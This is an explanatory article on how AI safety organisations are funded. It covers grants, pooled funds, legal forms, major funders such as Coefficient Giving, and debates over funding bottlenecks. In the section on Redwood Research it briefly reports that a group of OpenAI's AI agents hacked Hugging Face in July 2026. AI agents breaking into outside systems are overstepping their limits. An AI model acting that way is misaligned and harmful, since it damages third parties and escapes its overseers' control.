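# How AI safety organisations are funded: philanthropic grants, universities and private companies

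## How money reaches an AI safety organisation

AI safety organisations mainly try to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. Some study how to make AI models do what people intend, which is called alignment. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, train newcomers, or work on laws and standards. They range from a couple of organisers running an online programme to research institutes with budgets in the tens of millions of dollars. Most are nonprofits, and few could support themselves by selling services, because safety benefits people whether or not they pay for it. They rely mainly on donations, a large part of which comes from a few wealthy donors with ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find where money and work do the most good. Universities, governments and AI companies supply smaller amounts.

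### What the money buys

Most of the money pays for people's time. AI Safety Camp, a remote programme in which newcomers spend about three months on a research project, is near the bottom of the funding scale. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, organiser Remmelt Ellen set out four funding levels. For $15,000, the organisers would help ten projects along without running a full programme. For $40,000, plus about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, two organisers would earn $30,500 each and take on 25 projects. Adding a third organiser would raise the target to $70,000. The $300,000 level would add stipends of $1,500 for each project leader and $1,000 for each team member, plus fees, for more than 150 people. Donors on the page gave $45,115, which was enough for the two organisers but far too little for the stipends.

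METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent $8.2 million in 2024. The tax figures in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* show that about half of that went on pay, and that the best-paid member of technical staff received $243,560. Contributions made up 99.7% of METR's $13.6 million income. The surplus left it with enough money to cover about eight months of costs, a reserve that AI Safety Camp has never had. METR also relies on free access to AI companies' models for much of its work, so its spending understates the resources it uses.

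The cost of computing power sets this field apart from most charity work. MATS, a nonprofit that trains alignment researchers, offers fellows on its winter 2027 programme a stipend of $6,400 a month and, on the technical tracks, up to $16,000 a month for computing. It also covers housing, meals and travel. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, now encourages grantees to ask for more money for both stipends and computing, as it explained in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Funding also pays for events. The research institute FAR.AI plans to use the 2025 funding commitments it announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) to double its team of 15 researchers, start fellowships, and hold three alignment workshops a year, up from two.

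### The routes

The simplest route is a foundation grant. A grantmaker is a person or body that investigates applicants and decides or recommends who receives a donor's money. The recipient can spend a general support grant on anything within its purpose, while a project grant is tied to one piece of work. *Support us*, the donor page of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, lists $22.7 million of general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, along with gifts labelled for purposes such as a compute budget or a public tracker of data centres. Coefficient and several other large funders mostly seek out recipients themselves. A funder that wants applications on a particular subject publishes a request for proposals (RFP). The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 RFP, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offered up to $300,000 in one tier and up to $1 million in another,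 for work lasting one or two years.

Large grants often come in parts. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, has the biggest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The $160 million is therefore a commitment (money promised over time) rather than a disbursement (money that has left the funder's account).

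In a pooled fund, many donors contribute money and professional grantmakers decide how to divide it. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors founded in London, has run such funds for both small and large donors. Its public Emerging Challenges Fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* describes a private fund for donors giving more than $100,000, which raised $20 million in nine months and paid $11.1 million of that to 18 organisations. Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets it back confidential or riskier projects. The public fund is now closing, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, so small donors have one fewer option.

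In regranting, a donor gives money to a person or organisation that then chooses the final recipients. Resolution's own grant includes a small budget for regranting. Funders also help pay one another's running costs. In January 2025, for example, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $602,000 towards the running costs of EA Funds, which distributes other donors' money.

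A researcher with a university post draws a salary from the university, and outside grants pay for assistants, equipment or extra time. These grants go to the institution. Good Ventures, for example, gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $3.6 million for research on AI trends. Universities usually keep part of such a grant for buildings, administration and services, known as indirect costs or overhead. Funders negotiate this charge. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technology, capped overhead at 10% in a funding call that closed in October 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

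AI companies also pay for outside research, either directly or through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the California Institute of Technology. The companies often give access to their products instead of money. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists OpenAI accounts valued at an estimated $120,000 and a Google award worth about $100,000.

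Some organisations earn part of their income by selling services. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, also owns a conference campus in Berkeley. Clients paid it about $3.2 million in 2025 to use the campus, which cost $3.6 million to run, including mortgage interest. The campus therefore left no surplus for the website, which still depended on donations. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on measuring the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

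Unlike all of these, an investment gives the funder shares and a chance of getting the money back. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but Manifund reports that by default the shares go to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to let Coefficient make policy grants without having a financial interest in the companies that policy would affect.

### Legal forms

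American law shapes much of this funding because the largest donors are American. The usual form for a safety organisation is the 501(c)(3), a charity named after its section of the US tax code. Donors may deduct their gifts from taxable income, and foundations can fund such a charity with little paperwork. In return, it may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates for office. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, can lobby as much as its purpose requires and take some part in elections, but its donors get no income tax deduction. A private foundation pays a penalty tax on any grant it earmarks for lobbying. The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call barred lobbying and political activity from every project it would fund. Deductible gifts and foundation grants are therefore harder to spend on changing the law, so groups that want to campaign often set up a 501(c)(4)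 beside their charity and look for individual donors willing to forgo the deduction.

A project without its own charity can use fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and administers the project's money, usually for a fee. Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, sought $954,800 for a year's work, including $47,600 (about 5%) for its sponsor, Ashgro, to cover accounting, legal support and the use of Ashgro's nonprofit status. MATS spent its early years under the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative before incorporating separately.

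A donor-advised fund (DAF) is an account at a charity. The donor puts in money or shares, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which charities should receive them. The host charity legally owns the assets and nearly always follows the donor's advice, though it may not pay individuals from a DAF. DAFs suit founders and employees whose wealth is in company shares, but they can make gifts hard to trace. MATS's cash gifts for 2025 total about $20.9 million. Coefficient Giving is listed as the source of $11.8 million through National Philanthropic Trust and $3.6 million through Silicon Valley Community Foundation, two charities that host many DAFs. Another $4.6 million came from the Good Ventures Foundation. All three amounts trace back to Coefficient and its main backers, who together account for 96% of the year's cash, though a reader who looked only at who sent the payments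 would count three donors.

For-profit safety groups often choose to be public benefit corporations (PBCs), as Anthropic did. A PBC's charter requires it to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Unlike a charity, a PBC can sell shares, but donors cannot deduct gifts to it from their taxable income. A foundation that wants to support a PBC must either invest in it or take extra steps to ensure that a grant serves a charitable purpose.

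### The main funders

Manifund, an online grant platform, keeps a running list of who gives to AI safety. These are its figures as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
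| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m |
| Sum of the rows | about $566m | about $1.85bn |

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons is a new joint grant round with a similar design. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academic work. BlueDot Impact is a training organisation that began making small grants at scale in 2026. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the older Long-Term Future Fund in August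 2026.

Longview mainly advises major philanthropists, and its own funds are a smaller part of its business. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018 to do this advisory work. Most of the money in its row comes from the donors it advises, who give it where Longview recommends. It advises people who give at least $1 million a year.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, focuses on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. It also invests in companies, and EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists stakes in Anthropic's Series A and Series B funding rounds. Macroscopic says it puts up to $100 million a year into grants and investments, and that its causes include animal welfare.

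Astralis, a British foundation with a Swedish sister foundation, pools money from more than a dozen donors and supports safety work in Europe and Asia, including China. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and it does not accept unsolicited applications.

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, started AISTOF in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly. The fund pools money from several donors and has made more than 150 grants with about one full-time staff member.

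Manifund started the same year. Austin Chen built it as a site where applicants post their proposals publicly, and where anyone can donate to a project or leave the choice to a regrantor with a budget for grants. In 2025, it moved about $6 million to 144 projects, an average of about $41,000 each.

The GTR AI Safety Fund is the newest of the group. The German technology investor Jan Beckers launched it in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years, mostly on individuals and young organisations. Anyone can apply at any time.

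According to the table, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Its giving more than doubles between the two years, but the total from all other funders rises more than fivefold, from about $157 million to $852 million. Much of that rise comes from the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million. That figure is Manifund's estimate, and the foundation had published no list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November. Without the foundation's money, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics. If, for illustration, a quarter of it went to biosecurity, Coefficient's share of the AI money would be about 47%.

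The totals are also uncertain, because some dollars are counted twice when one funder pays another. For example, Coefficient made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, and AISTOF sends some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the general picture. Joint programmes can cause double counting outside the table too. The UK's AI Security Institute has raised £27 million for its Alignment Project from governments, companies and philanthropies, and each backer can fairly report its share as its own giving.

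Other grants do not appear on public lists. Coefficient's database omits the $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its causes but had paid out nearly $200 million. Longview's $200 million was a target from hiring materials it has since taken down, and the BlueDot and Manifund figures are annual estimates based on ten months of actual giving. The table gives no 2025 figure for Astralis, although Astralis paid out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. The table also excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety staff and most government money.

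Counting by funder also hides how much money comes from one couple. Tuna and Moskovitz are Coefficient's main funders, and Moskovitz is separately providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and about $5 million of Lightcone Commons' first round. Unless Coefficient's $1 billion already includes those sums, the couple's share of the 2026 total is closer to 56% than 54%.

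## Coefficient Giving: the largest funder

Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007 to find the charities that do the most good per dollar. Tuna and Moskovitz, who are married, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011. The two organisations ran a joint project to look for promising causes beyond GiveWell's own list. The project was first called GiveWell Labs and later Open Philanthropy, and it became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). GiveWell and Coefficient remain tied through Tuna, who chairs Coefficient and sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, who sits on Coefficient's.

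Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Few people worked on the subject then, so the early grants mostly went to training programmes and young research centres, which had a lot of freedom in how they used the money. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, looked back on those years in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Some small grants went to projects that later grew, such as the $250,000 given in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS. Other grants still attract criticism, notably one to OpenAI in 2017. Berger worked on global health at the time and doubted that AI was as important as his colleagues thought, or that funders could do as much useful work on it.

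Coefficient Giving adopted its new name on 18 November 2025 to bring in more donors. It turned its programme areas into funds that other philanthropists can join, and invited anyone who gives more than $250,000 a year to get in touch (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, supplied over $100 million in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. The total for 2025 across all causes was a little over $1 billion, so about four-fifths still came from Good Ventures. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put the likely total for 2026 at $2 billion.

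### From first conversation to renewal

Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees itself rather than through applications. A staff member, the grant investigator, identifies a promising person or organisation and arranges a conversation. If it goes well, the investigator writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague, who decides whether to investigate further. The aim is to reject weak ideas before candidates spend days on paperwork. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff often skip this stage when someone has answered an open call, or when a renewal is not much larger than the previous grant. Certain senior staff can also make "discretionary" grants from a small budget of their own without the standard approvals.

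The investigation takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the candidate's time, or four to six months for a complex or multi-year commitment. The investigator asks what the work is, why it would matter and what could go wrong. They also ask what the organisation would do with grants of different sizes, to see what the extra money would buy.

For a cause such as lead poisoning, where blood tests measure results, Coefficient tries to estimate the good done per dollar. Its staff find these estimates less useful for catastrophic risks, because nobody can observe a small fall in the chance of a disaster, so they rank proposals against one another and rely on intermediate goals. Coefficient still speaks of a "bar", the minimum good per dollar it expects from a grant, and its staff reject work they consider useful if it falls below that level.

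The investigator then submits the full written case for the grant to the people who must approve it, who often decide within two weeks. Payment takes longer because Coefficient Giving LLC, the company that employs most of the staff, seldom pays grants itself. It recommends them to a separate body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or a charity that hosts donor-advised funds, which carries out legal checks and sends the money. More than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage are paid. Because the paying body varies, Coefficient's grants appear under several names in recipients' accounts. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for an individual or an American nonprofit, 50 days for an American university and 76 days for a university abroad.

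After that, Coefficient asks for formal reports only where the law requires them, and the investigator checks progress by phone or with a form, commonly every six months. As the grant nears its end, an investigator reviews what the organisation has done with it and decides whether to recommend another. Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* describes exit grants, which give a group that is losing its funding time to adjust, often one more year at the same annual rate. This is the farm animal team's practice, though, and even there Coefficient does not guarantee an exit grant.

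Grantmakers and grantees in a field this small often know one another. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, each investigator keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors who might come up in grant work. The legal team then recommends telling the approvers about the relationship, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the case. The organisation's leadership has such ties too. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. The policy deals with one relationship at a time, so it does less to address the risk that people who share friends and training may also share blind spots.

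### Fewer signatures and a search for founders

Open Philanthropy once required that at least 90% of a programme officer's grantmaking be of a kind that founders Karnofsky and Tuna could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. That share could include grants they might not find persuasive, up to 40% of the officer's total. The remaining 10% was exempt from this requirement.

The technical AI safety team loosened its procedures in 2025 by publishing a detailed request for proposals and simplifying approval for the proposals it received. Berger reported in his letter that the team made more than 200 grants worth $157 million that year, up from $46 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving simplified approval more widely in 2026, announcing in September that a typical AI or biosecurity grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Investigations are also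 shorter. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

Coefficient said it was hurrying because AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and because a wave of new donations may arrive at about the same time. Organisations need months or years to hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more to them than the same sum in two years. This is a good argument for speed as long as the grants are sound. But with one approver, fewer people can catch an investigator's mistake, and the grants are larger than they used to be. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that Coefficient had made by September 2026 were made that year.

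Coefficient has also changed what it funds. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, thinks dozens of useful organisations do not exist yet. His examples include a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. His team received too few good applications to fill these gaps, so it started looking for people who could found the missing groups. In September 2026 Coefficient turned that search into a public programme, *Project Tailwind*, which invites "philanthropic founders" to come forward. The team also uses talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals.

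Tailwind's funding stages are modelled on venture capital. A pre-seed grant of $200,000 to $2 million pays for 9 to 18 months of planning and team-building, and founders don't need a legal entity. Seed funding ranges from $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months and requires founders to have their own legal entity or a fiscal sponsor. The top tier ranges from $20 million to more than $200 million. Founders whose early work goes well may ask for the next stage after as little as three months. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, promising candidates write a proposal and then pitch it at a short meeting, while the strongest can go straight to the meeting. Coefficient is willing to fund competitive salaries and will consider public benefit corporations, but does not expect to fund other for-profit companies. Software filters out submissions that are off-topic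 or appear to be AI-written, and some applicants will get no reply.

Coefficient concedes in its advice to founders that the comparison with venture capital has a weak point. A safety organisation has no sales to show whether it is on the right track, as a young company does, so it could keep doing useless work as long as its funder was pleased with it. Tailwind's founders will depend heavily on the judgement of the people who hear their pitches.

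### The totals, and why they disagree

Starting an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant to an existing one. Muehlhauser's team closed a request for proposals to free up time for starting organisations. Berger warned in March 2026 that prioritising this work might keep Coefficient's AI giving from rising dramatically that year.

Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up the field) still rose, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. AI work has grown from about a third of all its giving to about half.

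Coefficient reports its biosecurity funding separately, at $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. The $1 billion is therefore AI funding, although Manifund describes it as covering catastrophic risks in general. The estimate that Coefficient supplies a little over half of the field's money in 2026 doesn't need to be reduced to exclude biosecurity.

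The figures are commitments, and donors will pay some of the money much later. For example, Coefficient recommended $68 million over three years to renew its support for Epoch AI. Epoch's donor page lists $22.7 million for October 2026, a third of that total and probably the first year's instalment.

Adding up the grants in Coefficient's public database gives different totals. Manifund did this in autumn 2026 for the two funds most relevant to AI.

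| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Database: Navigating Transformative AI Fund | $324.3m (189 grants) | $240.6m so far (75 grants) |
| Database: Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund | $85.0m (43 grants) | $46.3m so far (13 grants) |

The two database figures for 2025 add up to $409 million, $58 million more than Coefficient's own total of $351 million. The totals differ partly because Coefficient's covers three kinds of AI work, while the second fund supports work on catastrophic risks more broadly. The first fund alone comes to less than Coefficient's total, so the second fund must include some of the AI grants, the database must be missing some, or both.

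Coefficient Giving's public list of grants is missing some. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that publication is normally delayed by a few months, and that staff sometimes wait for the recipient to announce the grant first. Staff withhold a few grants that could endanger the recipient or undermine its work, and they combine similar grants into a single entry. Combined entries would explain why the list shows only 189 grants for 2025 from the fund that includes the technical safety team, although that team alone made more than 200.

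Entries also change after publication. In the two weeks before 1 October 2026, the Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff gave some grants a new date or category. The database is a poor guide to the current year. Its 2026 grants in both funds total $287 million, less than Coefficient committed in August, and it lacks the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute as well as the Resolution and Redwood grants. Coefficient's own series is better for measuring growth, since it appears to count the same kinds of work each year. The database is more useful for looking up who received what, though grants take time to appear in it.

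### Resolution, Redwood and Epoch

The largest of the missing grants went to Resolution, originally called Sequent, and is the clearest example of the new approach. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, and his colleagues want to use AI systems to speed up the mathematical theory of alignment, and to combine that theory with rigorous experiments. They argue that the best systems can now make real progress on theoretical questions, and that researchers can check theory against firmer standards than a rising test score. They plan to have a large group of researchers work closely together and to use a lot of computing power, though not to train large models.

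The grant combines a $108 million base with $52 million that depends on hiring and computing, because nobody could know in advance how many good researchers would join or how much of their work they could automate. The split protects Coefficient from paying for researchers who are never hired, and it lets Irving plan for a larger organisation without applying again. Resolution's announcement gives no hiring targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the conditions are.

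Coefficient confirmed Resolution's funding six weeks after the first conversation. It usually takes four to six months just to investigate complex, multi-year commitments. The sum is nearly as large as everything Coefficient committed to this kind of work in 2024. Resolution will pay well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, though it cannot match the shares that AI companies give their staff. The higher pay should help it recruit from those companies, but may also make hiring harder for small nonprofits that want the same people.

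Redwood Research and Epoch AI had long records with Coefficient, whose staff encouraged both to propose larger plans. Redwood received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith, and in 2026 Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million for the next two years. Between the grant and the recommendation, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Redwood was one of two main outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach. Epoch's $68 million is more than double what Coefficient gave it over the previous four years, and will help it roughly triple its capacity. Resolution, Redwood and Epoch together account for about $298 million, close to 30% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

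### Depending on one funder

Resolution starts with Coefficient as its only funder, but Irving's team hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once it has results. With their old partner GiveWell, Coefficient and Good Ventures limit their support for operations to 20% of its operating expenses. An AI safety organisation that tried to keep to the same limit would have trouble raising the other 80%.

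FAR.AI shows why an organisation's independence is hard to judge from a list of its donors. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the institute thanked "a diverse group of leading organizations" for their 2025 commitments. It named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a think tank at Georgetown University) and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, but did not state how much each had committed.

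Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, copied from an entry in Coefficient's grants database, lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years, dated September 2025. Its purpose matches FAR.AI's announced plans for a larger technical team, a fellowship and internship programme, and a governance team. This grant made up about 96% of the total if the total was $30 million, and about 82% if it was $35 million.

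Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records another Coefficient grant to FAR.AI that year, $6.65 million over two years, awarded in April 2025 for events and other field-building. Good Ventures also lists $2.42 million over two years for communications, apparently from the same month. The three grants total about $37.7 million, more than the $30 million in FAR.AI's headline. FAR.AI may have left out one or both of the smaller grants, or it may have used "over $30 million" loosely. Either way, the other four funders can have supplied only a small part of the money, unless the true total was far above the advertised figure.

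FAR.AI argued that diversified funding would help it stay independent and survive changes in the funding climate. Having five funders is better than having one if the other four could keep FAR.AI open when the largest leaves. With these shares they could not, at least not at the planned size. FAR.AI also makes grants to academics and independent researchers, and according to its *Grantmaking*, it funds these with a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient therefore indirectly funds the researchers who receive them, perhaps without their having dealt with it.

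A dominant funder can have advantages. Coefficient's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and seen the results, and recipients tell them things they would not publish. A funder of this size can also commit to years of support in one decision. Berger told Smith that groups like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This is probably true, but it supports philanthropy in general and leaves open whether so much of the money should depend on one organisation's view.

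Berger himself warned in his letter against a funder that thinks it has all the answers and slots grantees into its plan "almost like subcontractors". The risk grows as Coefficient decides which organisations should exist and then recruits people to run them. Researchers who see the problem differently can still apply elsewhere, but the other funders have much smaller budgets.

More donors will only partly reduce recipients' dependence on Coefficient. It now advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of them able to give billions. For those who want to choose their own grants, it prepares a list of options, especially in areas where it thinks a wider range of funders matters. A donor who picks from the list makes the recipient less dependent on Good Ventures' money, but the recipient still depends as much as before on the good opinion of Coefficient's staff, who wrote the list.

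### What is in short supply?

A billion dollars is available to commit and more is on the way, so a lack of money no longer looks like the obvious limit on AI safety work. People in the field disagree about what limits it now.

Muehlhauser thinks the constraint on giving is a shortage of grantmakers. In a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving in spring 2026, he wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but only a tiny number of advisers could find and check the opportunities. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one person fewer, he wrote, that money would usually "just sit in an account for another year". Its hiring rounds often ended with fewer recruits than planned, and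 it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. One reason, according to Berger's letter, is that some of the people Coefficient wants could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company.

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), did not think the money had to wait. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: METR, MATS, Apollo Research, Palisade and Tarbell. SFF hires people part-time, gives them a month or two to look for groups like these, and lets them use common sense to direct millions of dollars to those that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that either this method works, in which case Coefficient can use it too and doesn't need to beg for staff, or it doesn't, in which case SFF is doing harm and should stop.

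Alexander also criticised Coefficient's recruiting. Julian Hazell, one of Muehlhauser's colleagues, had earlier written that Coefficient needed fairly senior people, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. Alexander said that appeals for help that leave this out lead thousands of clever people to spend effort on applications that have no chance.

Muehlhauser replied that he did not fully agree with Hazell. He said generalist posts often suited people straight out of university, and listed four colleagues, including Hazell, who had joined that way and were soon directing large sums. But he said Coefficient could take on only so many beginners before it needed more managers. Another commenter pointed out that all four colleagues had been to Harvard or Oxford.

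On the five organisations he declined to comment one by one. He gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient thinks well of might still be short of money:

- The group wants a wider range of funders, and money from outside Coefficient is harder to get.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough per dollar to clear Coefficient's bar.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient cannot re-examine every grantee every few months.
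- It is waiting for a renewal or an expansion that no investigator has had time to look at.

He added that sometimes a large grant had already gone through but the news had not spread. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year.

As for the dilemma, Muehlhauser thought many of SFF's choices were groups that Coefficient was happy to fund generously. He had doubts about some others because of things he knew, and wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same grants. He also said that new recruits, at least on his own team, would probably spend most of their time working out strategy and finding founders. This is slower than answering applications, which was nearly all that SFF did, as far as he knew.

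The reply answers only part of the objection. Two of the four reasons, the queue for renewals and the lack of time to re-examine recent grantees, are shortages of staff. They also mean that good organisations are waiting for money, which was Alexander's complaint, and a quicker, rougher check would shorten the wait. More grantmakers would not help with the other two reasons. Coefficient would still turn down a group if it thought the extra money would do too little good, and an organisation that wants other funders would still need their money. Someone else in the discussion suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each applicant. This would take little effort and would let SFF fill the funding gaps that Coefficient had no objection to filling.

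However, Alexander's remedy is too small for the sums Muehlhauser has in mind. Giving $10 million to each of five groups would use $50 million, or 5% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Funders who have to spend tens of billions on the field will quickly run out of well-known organisations to support.

EA Funds bases its case for the Transformative AI Fund on a forecast that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to American philanthropy. It argues that the AI safety field has too few organisations to use its share. Plenty of courses and fellowships train people, but there is much less help for those who want to start an organisation. Founders are also scarce, partly because they must give up a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens, and many large funders do not make grants that small.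 The fund expects most of its new projects to achieve little and counts on a few large successes.

Tailwind is based on a similar diagnosis, but the two programmes look for founders differently. Coefficient publishes a list of organisations it would like to see, though founders may propose others, and its smallest Tailwind grant is $200,000. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives less than $150,000. It takes ideas from anyone because its managers expect some of their best grants to go to projects they would never have thought to request. If a dominant funder has overlooked parts of the field, the fund's approach is more likely to reach them.

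Muehlhauser was recruiting grantmakers and EA Funds was raising money for new organisations, so each had an interest in its answer. Events in 2026 give both some support. Coefficient committed $352 million in August with a staff it called too small, which suggests that simpler approvals and larger renewals can let each grantmaker handle much more money. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grantmaking teams, so a billion dollars would be about $23 million per person. In September Coefficient still described staff time as its main constraint. By 15 October it had finished a hiring round for its AI programmes and had no jobs to advertise, and its careers page directed would-be founders to Tailwind.

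## The Long-Term Future Fund: small grants from the Centre for Effective Altruism

From 2017 to 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was an obvious place to apply for someone who needed $20,000 to spend six months on a research idea. Project Tailwind is not meant for such applicants. The LTFF collected donations from the public and gave them mostly to individuals and new projects, increasingly for work on AI risk.

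The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, which also runs funds for global development, animal welfare and the EA movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which organises the movement's conferences, courses and online forum, started EA Funds in 2017, separated from it in 2020 and took it back on 1 July 2025. CEA spent $21.8 million on running costs in 2025 and grew from 42 staff to 66, according to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026).

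When EA Funds and CEA announced their merger in April 2025, they promised that public donations to a fund would pay only for that fund's grants. Both organisations still relied on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, to help cover their running costs, but by then it put no money into the grants themselves.

### Part-time managers and small grants

The LTFF made its first grant in March 2017. Andrew Critch wanted $50,000 to start the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that later housed MATS. The fund's manager gave him $14,838, which was all the money the fund had. EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) briefly explains that the idea made sense and that the manager knew Critch and believed he could carry it out.

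By 2019 several managers shared the decisions. In April they recommended $923,150 for 23 recipients (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). Twenty were individuals, none of whom got more than $70,000. The recommended grants included $70,000 to expand the forecasting site Metaculus and $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on how to limit an AI system's side effects. Another $28,000 was to give maths olympiad contestants copies of a Harry Potter fan novel that teaches scientific reasoning. CEA then checked that each grant was feasible and fitted its charitable purposes.

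The managers worked on the fund part-time, and most had other jobs in the field as researchers, policy specialists or heads of organisations. The fund relied on people who did safety work to judge it well. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) explained in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the managers leaned towards funding a project if one of them was very excited and the others were neutral, because they thought one person's excitement was more likely than general agreement to identify the rare big success. They voted on disputed cases. A $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for newcomers, passed although two managers who had examined it closely doubted it was good enough.

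Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's longest-serving managers, kept recommending grants to Turner while doubting his research directions. Turner's work was better than Habryka had expected, and he thought it more important to reward research that proved him partly wrong than research whose value he already took for granted. By 2023 the fund had approved $220,000 for another year of Turner's research, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

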